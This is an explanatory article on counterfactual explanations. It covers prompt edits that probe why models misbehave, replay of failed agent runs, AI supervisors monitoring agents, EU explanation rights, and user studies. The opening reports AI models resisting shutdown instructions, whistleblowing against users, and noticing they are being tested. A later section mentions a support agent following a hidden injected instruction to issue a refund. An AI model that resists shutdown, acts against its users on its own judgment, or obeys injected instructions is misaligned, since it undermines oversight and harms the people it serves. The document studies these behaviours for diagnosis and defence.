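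CHIVE includes two checks for confounded edits. A model that has not seen the results describes what each edit changed and flags any that altered more than one thing. Another agent then writes its own version of the edit from a description of the edit's purpose and tests whether the effect returns. Each check removed about 10 percent of the claims. Someone investigating a single incident can do something similar by making several different edits aimed at the same cause. If they all move the rate of misbehavior in the same direction, the change is less likely to be a side effect of one particular wording.

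Edits can also change whether a model treats the situation as a test. In the shutdown experiments, Gemini's reasoning often included the idea that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. Stating clearly that shutdown took priority clarified which instruction to follow, but it also made the puzzle interpretation less likely, so the higher compliance could have come from either change.

Singh and colleagues looked for this problem in the whistleblowing case. Kimi K2.5 mentioned a possible test in fewer than 10 percent of runs, and its whistleblowing rate was nearly the same in those runs as in the others. They excluded these runs from the main analysis. Even if the excluded runs had made up 10 percent of the total and had all gone the same way, including them would have moved the original rate of 65 percent only to somewhere between 58.5 and 68.5 percent. This difference is too small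 to explain the 30-point effect of the ethical content, but it could matter for the 6-point effect of the country.

A model may also respond to signs that it is being tested without mentioning them. A developer can reduce this risk by using realistic files and tasks, and by checking whether an edit changes how often the model mentions testing. If it does, the developer should try another edit that targets the same cause before drawing a conclusion.

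## What does replaying an agent's failed run with one step changed show?

An agent may take dozens of actions after reading its prompt. If a developer edits the prompt and starts a fresh run, the agent makes all of those choices again, so the original mistake may disappear for reasons unrelated to the edit. Counterfactual replay tests a single step of a failed run instead:

1. Restore the agent's environment, such as its files and databases, to the state just before the step.
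2. Carry out a different action in place of the original one, and show the agent the result.
3. Let the same agent continue on its own until it finishes.
4. Repeat this several times, and compare the success rate with that of continuations from the original action.

### Why a label is weaker evidence

In much research on agent failures, a person or a model reads the transcript and labels the "decisive step", but nobody replays the run to check whether a different action there would have made it succeed. *DoVer* (2025), an earlier paper on debugging teams of agents, treats such a label as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

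Readers of the same transcript often disagree about which step to correct. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, had three annotators mark the earliest step worth correcting in 536 failed runs. All three chose the same step in 74 percent of the runs. The most visible step can also be the wrong one to correct. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a support agent that reads a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The refund is the visible step, but the agent decided to issue it one step earlier.

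Consistent labels may still only reflect a convention. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied customer-service agents that mostly failed by giving up while the goal was still within reach. No single action ruined these runs, so by convention the label marks the point where the agent gave up, which is usually the last step. In groups of runs dominated by such failures, a rule that always named the last step matched 67 to 96 percent of the labels without using any information about what happened in the run. Replay confirmed that an action had put the goal out of reach in only 66 of 596 failures. On failures with a confirmed step, the last-step rule did little better than guessing.

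### ReplayRCA and the placebo replay

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use replay to score how well models diagnose failures. The diagnosing model reads a failed run, picks one step and proposes one replacement action. Its score is

causal repair = successes after the replacement / k − successes after the original action / k

where k is the number of continuations of each kind, here five. If 4 of 5 continuations succeed after the repair and 0 of 5 succeed after replaying the original action, the score is +80 points.

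The second term is the placebo replay, which restores the same state and restarts the agent in the same way but changes nothing. Without it, a lucky second attempt would count as a repair. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 of them failed at least once. Rerunning the 536 failed tasks up to three times, with no guidance, produced an accepted answer in 6.9 percent of them. In one task, the agent had to find how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago over ten years. On the rerun, it gave the accepted answer of 30 percent but acknowledged that it had relied on general historical patterns because it still lacked the data.

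The chance of recovery was higher in ReplayRCA. When Canale and Soulis replayed the agent's own action at a random step, the agent then succeeded 27.7 percent of the time. A diagnosing model that changed nothing would therefore have appeared to repair more than a quarter of the failures.

The runs come from a simulated back office of an online retailer, where agents issue refunds, handle product recalls and email customers. A program checks the final records exactly, so no model judges the outcome. In one run, only the email to the customer failed the check. The table shows some of the proposed repairs.

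| Step | Replacement action | Successes after replacement | Successes after original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | Send a different email (seven models) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| 34 | Look up one of the customer's orders | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| 34 | Look up a different order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| 42 | Change a refund from €2.66 to €12.26 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

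The last repair scored below zero because the original refund was correct and the agent could not take back the new one. The placebo results also vary by step, so the placebo has to start from the same step as the repair.

### How well models diagnosed the failures

Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failed runs averaging 66 steps. They kept only failures that the agent tended to repeat on fresh attempts and rarely escaped when restarted. The diagnosing models could not send the agent advice, because the replay discarded or shortened any free text in the replacement action.

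The highest score was +51.3 points, from xAI's Grok 4.7, and the lowest was +32.3, from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. These scores don't reliably rank the models, because none of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With a larger reasoning budget, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored +47.4, which would have moved it from last place to fourth.

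Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. A single action can't correct several independent mistakes, and runs with three or more kinds of error in the final records scored an average of only +13.4. Runs where the errors were a missing refund and a missing or incomplete email averaged +73.5.

Always replacing the last step worked badly here. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when it could replace any step but +28.1 when it had to replace the last one. When models chose the last step themselves, however, 90 percent of the continuations succeeded, mostly because the run lacked only one final action.

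Scoring the models against labels would also have changed their ranking. If the step that most other models chose had been labeled correct, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would have come first, with 87 percent agreement across the failures, but it came eighth on causal repair.

### Explaining a failure and preventing one

Canale and Soulis then tested five models as live supervisors. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor received the run so far and either let the action proceed or replaced it. It could intervene only once per run and was not told whether the run would fail. The researchers mixed the 62 failing runs with 25 successful ones and deducted 5 points from the net score for each intervention.

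| Supervisor | Repair after the fact | Repair live, same failing runs | Interventions on the 25 successful runs | Net live score, all 87 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 | 2 | +29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Not tested | +43.5 | 3 | +27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 | 1 | +21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 | 8 | +19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 | 3 | +18.1 |

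GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing failures afterwards but had the lowest score as a live supervisor. On the same 62 failing runs, it scored 14.5 points lower live than afterwards, with a 95 percent interval from 5 to 23 points. The difference remained significant after correction for the four models compared. A developer who chose a supervisor by its diagnoses would have preferred GPT-6.1 Sol to Claude Haiku 5.5, even though Claude Haiku 5.5 did better live.

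The two tasks give a model different information. A model reviewing a failed run afterwards has the outcome and a record of what the agent did and discovered in later steps. A live supervisor has to judge from an unfinished run whether anything is going wrong, and whether to act now or save its only intervention for a later step. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise scores audits of a growing record separately from audits of a finished one.

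GPT-6.1 Sol tended to intervene early. In 40 percent of the runs, it did so before the step it later named in its own diagnosis. In 81 percent of the failing runs, its intervention made the agent read something, such as a document or an order, compared with 41 to 48 percent for the other supervisors. An agent that reads the right document early can still make the same mistake later, when the supervisor has no intervention left.

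The rule that live supervisors could act only before irreversible actions explains little of the gap, because 90 percent of GPT-6.1 Sol's later diagnoses named such a step anyway. The gap may exist because GPT-6.1 Sol reasoned less. It wrote about 1,000 tokens per check, while the two leading supervisors wrote about 5,900 and 8,700. The experiment did not vary the amount of reasoning for live supervisors.

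The result shows that a model can be good at explaining failures without being good at preventing them. It doesn't show how common this gap is, since the other three models tested in both roles had no significant difference. GPT-6.1 Sol's last place is also uncertain because GPT-6 Luna was only 1.6 points ahead.

The simulated office also limits the result. Small models produced all 62 failing runs, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the two leading supervisors, produced 41 of them. The agents made mistakes but did not try to deceive anyone. Most of the successful runs came from a different, stronger model, so a supervisor might have recognised that model's style instead of spotting the mistake. Canale and Soulis checked this with extra successful runs by the weaker agents. The supervisors intervened less often on these than on the stronger model's successes, but would have intervened more often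 if they had been relying on style.

Also, 71 percent of the runs were heading for failure, probably far more than a working business would tolerate. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 runs were. Gemini 3.8 Flash, at the same rates, would intervene on about 48 of those 50 and about 76 of the 950 good runs. Unneeded interventions did almost no harm in this office, but they might elsewhere.

### CausalFlow and minimal repairs

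ReplayRCA scores repairs that models propose. Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, use a similar procedure to generate repairs and keep them small. For each step of a failed run, a language model writes three alternatives. A step counts as responsible if at least one alternative turns the failure into a success. Among the successful alternatives, the method keeps the one with the highest

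minimality = (m / L) × (1 − ½ × difference in length / L)

Here m is the number of tokens that match the original step in the same position, and L is the length of the longer version. Replacing one token in a ten-token step gives 0.9. A small repair shows more precisely what was wrong than a large one, and the pair of original and corrected steps can serve as training data.

CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7 percent. The rate was 52.4 percent on school mathematics, 44.5 percent on medical browsing, 41.2 percent on programming and 21.9 percent on hard web-search questions. A simpler method has the model revise its whole answer. It repaired 80.3 percent on programming, but with larger edits.

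Several features of the experiment make these figures hard to compare with ReplayRCA's:

- On the two browsing tasks, a language model predicted whether the repaired run would succeed, instead of running it. A manual check of 30 repairs per task found that about 91 percent of the predicted successes were right on web search and 86 percent on medical browsing.
- The prompts that asked for repairs included the correct answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Leaving it out lowered the repair rate by 21 percentage points on web search and 6 on medical browsing.
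- Recording each run in the required format lowered accuracy on mathematics from 88.1 to 75.0 percent. The repairs brought it back to 88.1, so they only made up for this loss.

Bonagiri and colleagues also don't describe a placebo. If an agent had a 20 percent chance of recovering by luck each time it continued from a step, there would be a 49 percent chance that at least one of three continuations succeeded. Researchers using the method would then often blame a harmless step for the failure.

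Another way to keep the correct answer from leaking into a repair is to limit what the model writing it can see. *ToolAnchor* (Liu, Bi and colleagues, 2026) lets a stronger model read the whole failed run to choose a step, but gives it only the history before that step when it writes the replacement. The baseline was resuming 100 failed runs from the original context. Using the replacements raised success from 4 percent to 6 or 9 percent on text search, depending on the stronger model, and from 11 percent to 17 or 23 percent on visual search. These gains are smaller than ReplayRCA's, but the replacements relied only on information the agent had at the time.

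### When the fault is outside the model

Replacing an action can make a failed run succeed without showing why the agent chose the wrong one. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) gives an example from small agents that had to act on items in a workspace. In 45 to 67 percent of episodes across three models, the agent asked a reasonable question, received the answer and then asked again instead of acting.

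Zavattari and colleagues found that the surrounding software was leaving the agent's first question out of its context, so the agent could not see that it had already asked. When they included the question, the repetition fell to zero on both models they tested. A replay that replaced the second question with the correct action would have completed the task, but a developer might have concluded from it that the model needed retraining.

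The same behaviour can also come from the model itself. The researchers later used the corrected software to fine-tune one of these models to ask fewer unnecessary questions. The fine-tuned model repeated questions that the user had already answered in 9 to 15 of every 100 episodes, although it could see them. Since either the software or the model can be the cause, it is worth checking what the agent can see before changing the model, especially as this check takes little effort.

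A developer can combine the two approaches by restoring the environment and changing only the history that the agent sees. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) lists several such changes, including correcting an earlier error and attributing the same text to a different source. In one experiment it cites, moving the same wrong claim from a model's own reasoning to a user or tool message made the model 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct it explicitly.

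### Restoring the run and undoing its effects

A replay is a fair test only if the restored state matches the original, and a snapshot can miss part of that state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Copies of each state agreed with one another, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The snapshots had not recorded the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool failed. Once the researchers saved and restored that position, all 24 matched the original run.

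The final result was the same in every case, so checking only whether the task succeeded would have missed the problem. Comparing the copies with each other would have missed it too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want researchers to report how often an unedited replay matches the original run. In a related check, Canale and Soulis re-execute every earlier action and confirm that each result is identical before they change anything.

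This is harder outside a simulation. Luan and colleagues found that Wikipedia accepted a request in one original run but refused it in the replay because there had been too many requests. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) studies agents that operate a computer through its screen, and restores a state by repeating the saved clicks and keystrokes. Small timing differences can make this fail, so the researchers try up to three times and exclude runs that they cannot restore. This may exclude failures that depend on timing more often than other failures.

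Some real actions, such as sending an email, also can't be undone, and replaying a payment could make it twice, so Shah uses only mock tools. A developer who wants to replay failures from a working system needs a copy of it in which such actions have no outside effect. If the system doesn't record its earlier states, the developer may be unable to restore them.

### Chance and combined mistakes

An agent may continue differently from an identical state. With five continuations of each kind, a difference of 4 successes to 0 is unlikely to be chance, but 1 to 0 easily could be. ReplayRCA's average over 62 failures is therefore more reliable than its score for any one of them. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same failures a second time, its average score changed by 3.5 points, while its scores on individual failures changed by an average of 21 points.

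Chance also complicates the search for the step that mattered. When an agent redoes an early step, it also redoes every later one, so a harmless early step can appear to affect the outcome. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which a new decision still clearly changes the failure rate, after which the agent is bound to fail.

Some failures happen only when two mistakes occur together, just as some of the loan applicant's features changed the decision only in combination. Correcting either mistake prevents the failure, so each looks fully responsible when tested alone. Shah averages a step's effect over many combinations in which some steps are kept and the agent decides the others again. In an artificial test with three steps, where the run failed only if two particular steps were both wrong, this method assigned those two 0.44 and 0.45 of the responsibility and the third almost none.

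### A repair that works may not be the original cause

Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Making the agent read the policy can fix the run, and so can correcting the amount. ReplayRCA accepts either repair. Either is enough for an operator who needs this customer's refund to be right, but a developer who wants to prevent the next wrong refund has to find out why the agent skipped the policy, which correcting the amount doesn't show.

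The developer can test a suspected cause on new tasks. If the agent skips the refund policy because its instructions never mention one, telling it to check the policy should lower the rate of wrong refunds across many new runs. If the rate stays the same, the agent may be reading the policy and misapplying it, and the developer can replace a later step in the failed runs.

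## What can a person affected by a decision learn from a counterfactual?

Like operators and developers, people affected by a decision differ in what they need from an explanation. A refused loan applicant may want to understand the refusal, contest it or get a better decision next time. Researchers use the term "recourse" for a change the applicant could make to get a better decision.

Wachter and colleagues argued that counterfactuals can serve all three aims. *Show Me How* (Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert, 2025) lists these aims and adds that other researchers have found it hard to generate practical counterfactuals that meet them all. The loan formula illustrates why this is hard.

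### Three questions about one refusal

Suppose another applicant at the same bank has an income of 48, a debt ratio of 30 and one missed payment. She scores −0.46, so the bank refuses her a loan. But the missed payment belongs to somebody else. Without it she would score 0.04 and get the loan, so the false entry alone caused the refusal.

A search for recourse would not reveal this. Nobody can undo a missed payment, so the search holds that feature fixed and returns an income of 53.75. She might spend two years working towards a pay rise when she only needed to have the error corrected. A search meant to help her contest the decision has to vary the features that a search for recourse holds fixed.

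A counterfactual that changes an applicant's age has a different problem, because she can't control her age. Suppose the formula also added 0.05 points for every year of age above 30, and the original applicant, with an income of 40, is 30 years old. At 52 she would score exactly zero and get the loan. She learns that the bank uses her age, which may be grounds for a complaint if the law or the bank's own policy forbids it, but she would have to wait 22 years to qualify through age alone.

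| Counterfactual | For understanding | For contesting | For a better decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of 53.75 | Income matters, and she is this far short | Useful if the recorded income is wrong | A target, if her other features stay the same |
| No missed payment | The entry decided the case of the applicant earning 48 | Grounds for a correction if the entry is false | Nothing, if the entry is true |
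| Age of 52 | The model uses age | Possible grounds for a complaint | Nothing she can do |

A bank that runs one search and sends every applicant the result will therefore fail some of them. It could instead run separate searches or ask applicants what they want to know.

### The ten-euro phone contract

EU law on explanations focuses mainly on contesting decisions. The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a contract that cost 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough.

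The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide this information. The company replied that trade secrecy protected anything it had not already told CK. It had told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The score it had sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

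An Austrian court ruled against the company in 2019, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the company had already done enough. CK went to court again, and this time the judges appointed an expert to specify what the company had to disclose. The expert's minimum list was:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
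- the mathematical formula
- the value that she received on each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

With this information, CK could have recalculated her score and worked out counterfactuals for herself. She would have needed the intervals because raising an income from 41 to 49, for example, changes nothing if every income from 40 to 50 receives the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's answers.

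### What the Court held

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, how much of this is required under EU law. The Court of Justice held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated process worked and why it produced its result. A company cannot satisfy this right just by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Even if the system is complex, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used.

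The passage closest to counterfactuals concerns the kind of profiling CK experienced. In it, the Court wrote that the Vienna court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This allows a national court to accept counterfactual information but does not oblige companies to provide it, and "inter alia" leaves room for other kinds of explanation. The Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that such information "could in particular be appropriate", which sounds more like a recommendation, but the release is labelled unofficial and not binding on the Court.

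A single counterfactual might not be enough, even where a court accepts the general approach. If the bank tells the applicant only that it would have approved her with an income of 53.75, she doesn't learn that the bank also used her debt ratio and her missed payment. A sparse counterfactual is easier to read, but it leaves out data she may need to check.

The Court also said the right to this information is meant to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. Helping them get approved next time is not part of that purpose, so a company that offers only achievable targets could give useful advice and still fall short of its legal duty.

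Another part of the judgment, on the right to check one's own data, may be more useful to the applicant with the false missed payment. This right comes from a separate part of the same GDPR article and does not depend on any explanation of the model. A copy of her file would show her the false entry directly, whereas a counterfactual would show it only if the search happened to change that feature.

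The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides case by case how much the person may see. An applicant cannot rerun the bank's model to confirm that an income of 53.75 would have changed the result, but an authority given access to the model through this procedure could.

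The judgment left the outcome of CK's case to the Vienna court, and it binds other national courts that face a similar question. BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, interprets the judgment broadly and argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (January 2026) that an explanation must be detailed enough for people to recognise a possible violation of their rights and decide whether to complain. This is an advocacy position, and BEUC was still asking the EU for official guidelines when it published the paper.

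### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a similar right. Under the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can ask the organisation that made a decision for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right has several conditions:

- The organisation based its decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, other than one for critical infrastructure.
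- The decision has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree.
- The person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

Annex III of the AI Act includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those for detecting fraud (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR takes precedence. But the GDPR right centres on decisions that a system makes on its own, while Article 86 can also cover a decision that a loan officer makes after looking at a score. A counterfactual could help to explain the main elements of such a decision, but rerunning the model doesn't reveal the system's role in the procedure. To understand that role, the applicant would need to know how the officer used the score, and perhaps how often officers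 overrule it.

It is less clear when she can use this right. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems. The official text of the amendment on EUR-Lex postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, and keeps 2 August 2026 as the general date of application. The amendment did not change Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so read literally, the article has applied since 2 August 2026. Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), a guide on the Austrian social ministry's website, gave the same date before the amendment, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general date did not move.

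The right may have little effect in practice for now, because Article 6(2), which classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk, is in the postponed part of the Act. The European Commission's draft guidelines also give 2 December 2027 as the start date for Article 6(2), according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). A bank could therefore argue that its scoring system is not yet legally high-risk. An applicant could reply that the legislators postponed specific sections and chose not to postpone Article 86.

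The other provision is Article 111(2), which exempts high-risk systems in use before the postponed rules begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that keeps an old scoring model unchanged might therefore owe no explanation under Article 86 even after December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Until a court or the Commission settles these questions, the GDPR is the safer basis for a refused applicant's request.

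### Which changes people prefer

Neither right guarantees advice on how to get a better decision. Many lenders may want to offer it anyway, and then the advice has to suit the person who receives it. However, search methods usually treat the nearest counterfactual as the best one.

Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, tested this assumption on invented loan applications that listed income, credit score, employment type, education and the amount requested. In a pilot study, 20 online workers each saw 20 refused applications, with two possible routes to approval for each. They chose the nearer route 63.81 percent of the time, and the route that changed fewer features about 69 percent of the time.

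With two options, guessing would give 50 percent, so proximity was only a modest guide. But the result also depends on the alternative. The researchers had picked pairs in which the nearer route looked worse on a second measure, which weighted each feature by how hard they thought it was to change. Participants chose the route favoured by this measure only 36.29 percent of the time, so plain distance predicted their preferences better than distance weighted by the researchers' judgement of difficulty.

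The participants' comments suggest that the reason is that no single set of weights could fit all of them. One said they would rather move from a private employer to a government one than ask for a smaller loan. Another ranked improving their credit score as the second-easiest of the five changes, while a third ranked it as the hardest.

For the main study, Choudhury and colleagues therefore estimated separate weights for each of 41 people, who took part in two interviews of about an hour. In the first interview, each person chose between two routes in 25 scenarios. A statistical model used these choices to estimate how hard each change felt to that person, which gave the measure

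weighted distance = sum over features of wᵢ × |change in feature i| / range of feature i

where a larger wᵢ means that the person finds feature i harder to change. In the second interview, participants chose the route with the lower personal distance over the one with the lower plain distance 80.2 percent of the time.

In the original loan example, raising the applicant's income to 53.75 was a move of 1.38 deviations, and cutting her debt ratio to 11.67 was a move of 2.29. If she finds it twice as hard to raise her income as to cut her debts, doubling the income distance to reflect this gives 2.75. That is more than 2.29, so she would now prefer to cut her debts.

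Participants also had limits on how much they could change a feature. One ruled out any credit score above 780 because reaching it would take years of on-time payments. Another could not realistically increase income by more than 20 percent. For the original loan applicant, a 20 percent limit would cap income at 48, which rules out the target of 53.75 no matter how the search weights the features.

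Choudhury and colleagues combined the two findings in a two-stage model of how people choose. The model first discards every route that exceeds one of the person's limits, then picks the remaining route with the lowest personal distance. It predicted 27 of 32 choices correctly (84.37 percent), but with so few choices, the 95 percent Wilson interval runs from about 68 to 93 percent. The other 337 scenarios used to find people's limits had at most one acceptable route, which left no choice for the second stage. The researchers developed the model from the same data and acknowledge that it may fit those participants better than it would fit other people.

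These people were all imagining a refusal, and none had to make the change they chose. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024) asked people more directly whether they would act on advice. According to Choudhury and colleagues' summary of the study, willingness to accept a proposed route did not correlate with its proximity or sparsity, and participants described many of the optimised suggestions as unrealistic or undesirable. Both sets of findings indicate that a lender should not rely on distance alone. A simple remedy is to ask applicants for their limits before the search begins, instead of estimating them.

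### Counterfactuals explained by a chatbot

A conversation is one way to collect such limits. Bhattacharya and colleagues built a chatbot around a neural network that predicts cardiovascular disease from medical records. Their guidelines for such a system describe these steps:

1. Search for counterfactuals that change only features the patient can act on.
2. Remove suggestions that contradict common sense, using fixed rules.
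3. Have a language model judge whether the remaining advice is practical for this patient.
4. Explain the advice, and revise it when the patient objects or asks for something else.

An ordinary counterfactual search might recommend intensive running to an 80-year-old with a heart condition, because it has no information about what is safe for that person. In the conversation, the patient can say what is possible.

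In a study with 34 participants, Bhattacharya and colleagues found that the chatbot improved the recommendations people could act on. Participants who had used chatbots before used it more effectively than novices did. The research questions were about differences between these two groups, not about how either would have done with an ordinary counterfactual, so the study is better evidence about who benefits than about how much the conversation adds.

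Filtering the advice can also hide faults in the model. Bhattacharya and colleagues describe a diabetes model for which the search returns advice that an overweight young patient should exercise less. The fixed rules would rightly withhold this advice from the patient, but it suggests that the model has learned something wrong. A patient contesting her risk score would want to see it, and so would the developer. The developer should therefore log rejected suggestions instead of deleting them.

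Even sensible advice from a counterfactual is based only on how the model's prediction would change, so a patient who follows it may lower her predicted risk by more or less than her actual risk.

### Hidden assumptions, and what a lender can do about them

Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020) that the usefulness of advice based on counterfactuals depends on assumptions that are easy to overlook.

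Searches for counterfactuals usually scale each change by how much applicants differ on that feature, which doesn't measure how hard the change would be for any of them.

Another assumption is that a person can change one feature without affecting anything else. Suppose the bank also deducted 0.3 points from anyone who had been in their job for less than a year. If the applicant reached an income of 53.75 by changing employers, she would score −0.3, and the bank would refuse her again. Her actions also affect things that aren't in the bank's data. She could lower her debt ratio by selling a car and paying off the car loan, but she may need the car to get to work.

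Barocas and colleagues also object that the advice assumes a fixed model, but a bank may retrain its model before the applicant reapplies, which can invalidate the counterfactual. They add that people tend to read a target as a minimum, as Günther and colleagues' invented applicant did.

A lender can partly answer the objection about difficulty by offering several routes to approval, so that the applicant can judge for herself how difficult each one is. Giving ranges helps with changes that happen together. For the loan formula, the bank could send her this table of the lowest income it would accept, in thousands.

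| Debt ratio | No missed payments | One missed payment | Two missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 47.5 | 53.75 | 60 |
| 25 | 43.75 | 50 | 56.25 |
| 20 | 40 | 46.25 | 52.5 |

She can now see how a lower debt ratio or another missed payment would change the income she needs. If the missed payment on her file is an error, she can also see how much correcting it would lower that income. If the bank used a random forest, it would first have to check that no income above a stated minimum leads to a refusal.

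A stated validity period can solve the problem of retraining, which ranges don't. The bank might promise to approve her if she reaches the target within 12 months, even if it has replaced the model by then. She would then get the loan at an income of 53.75 even if retraining had raised the requirement to 56.25, so the bank would bear the risk of changing its model. Without a promise, the bank could quote 56.25 from the start to leave a margin, but she would then have to aim for a higher income than the current model requires. A promise is also risky for the bank if people can reach the target without becoming more likely to repay, as with the model that counted pets.

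Barocas and colleagues point out that, to give advice that suits the applicant's life, the bank would have to learn more about that life, which seems at odds with respecting her autonomy. Letting her set her own limits in a search tool reduces this problem, because the bank doesn't need to know her reasons.

More explanations also reveal more of the model. In the loan example, three routes to approval are an income of 53.75, a debt ratio of 11.67, or an income of 47.5 with no missed payment. If the applicant knows that the formula is a weighted sum, these three points are enough to work out the bank's whole approval rule:

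lowest accepted income = 25 + 0.75 × debt ratio + 6.25 × missed payments

A neural network would take far more points to copy, but a lender that wants to keep its model secret still has a reason to offer fewer routes. In the EU, the lender cannot decide alone how many to offer when an applicant has a right to an explanation.

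## Do people make better decisions when they see counterfactuals?

Researchers have seldom checked whether counterfactual explanations help people make better decisions. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on these explanations, of which only 21 percent included any user testing and about 7 percent tested specific properties of the method they proposed. Yet lenders that offer applicants several routes to approval expect them to choose better as a result, and companies that show counterfactuals to loan officers or doctors have similar hopes.

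### Five outcomes that are easy to confuse

Researchers who report that an explanation helped people may mean any of these things.

| Outcome | What the researcher measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | How people rate the explanation | A loan officer calls the counterfactual clear |
| Predicting the model | Whether people can tell what the model will output on a new case | She expects the model to refuse the next applicant, and it does |
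| Task accuracy | Whether people's own final decisions are right | She approves applicants who go on to repay |
| Reliance | How often people follow the model | She accepts 80 of its 100 recommendations |
| Appropriate reliance | Whether people follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong | She accepts its good recommendations and catches its mistakes |

Satisfaction is the easiest to measure. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), for instance, participants rated counterfactuals for understandability, plausibility and satisfaction. These ratings show which explanations people like, but someone can like an explanation and still make a worse decision.

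Reliance on a model is easy to mistake for a benefit. Suppose the loan officer reviews 100 applications with a model that is right about 70 and wrong about 30. She can only approve or refuse, so overruling a wrong recommendation always gives the right decision.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 50 of 70 | 60 of 70 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 10 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
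| Reliance | 60% | 80% |
| Correct final decisions | 70% | 70% |

Under-reliance (rejecting the model's output when it is right) falls from 29 to 14 percent, while over-reliance (accepting the output when it is wrong) rises from 33 to 67 percent. A researcher who measured only reliance might report that the explanations had built trust, and one who measured only accuracy would find no effect. But the officer now catches 10 of the model's 30 mistakes instead of 20, which matters if the bank employs her to catch them.

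Counting how often people agree with a model has another weakness, because they might have reached the same answer alone. Many researchers therefore have people decide first, then show them the model's advice and let them revise. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, describe two measures that use the first answer:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected / wrong first answers where the advice was right

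relative self-reliance = right first answers kept / right first answers where the advice was wrong

Ideally, people correct their wrong answers when the AI is right and keep their right answers when it is wrong. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) shows how far people can fall short of both. In the experiment, 108 people each answered 20 questions about planning meals for diabetes. When the AI was right, people corrected 200 of their 481 wrong first answers (42 percent). When it was wrong, they kept 109 of their 203 right first answers (54 percent). They also switched from a wrong answer to a right one 19 times despite the AI's bad advice.

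Overall accuracy still rose, from 65 to 68 percent, because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong. The AI alone was right 77.5 percent of the time, so people would have scored higher by accepting all its suggestions, including the wrong ones. People can therefore get a good average score without checking the model at all.

### Pricing houses with ranges and single counterfactuals

A counterfactual usually gives one value for each feature it changes. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested whether ranges of values work better. They randomly assigned 236 people to receive no explanations, feature importance scores, single-value counterfactuals or counterfactuals with ranges. The AI was a random forest that priced Dutch houses from ten features. Each counterfactual described a version of the house that the model would value at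 50,000 less.

Participants went through three stages:

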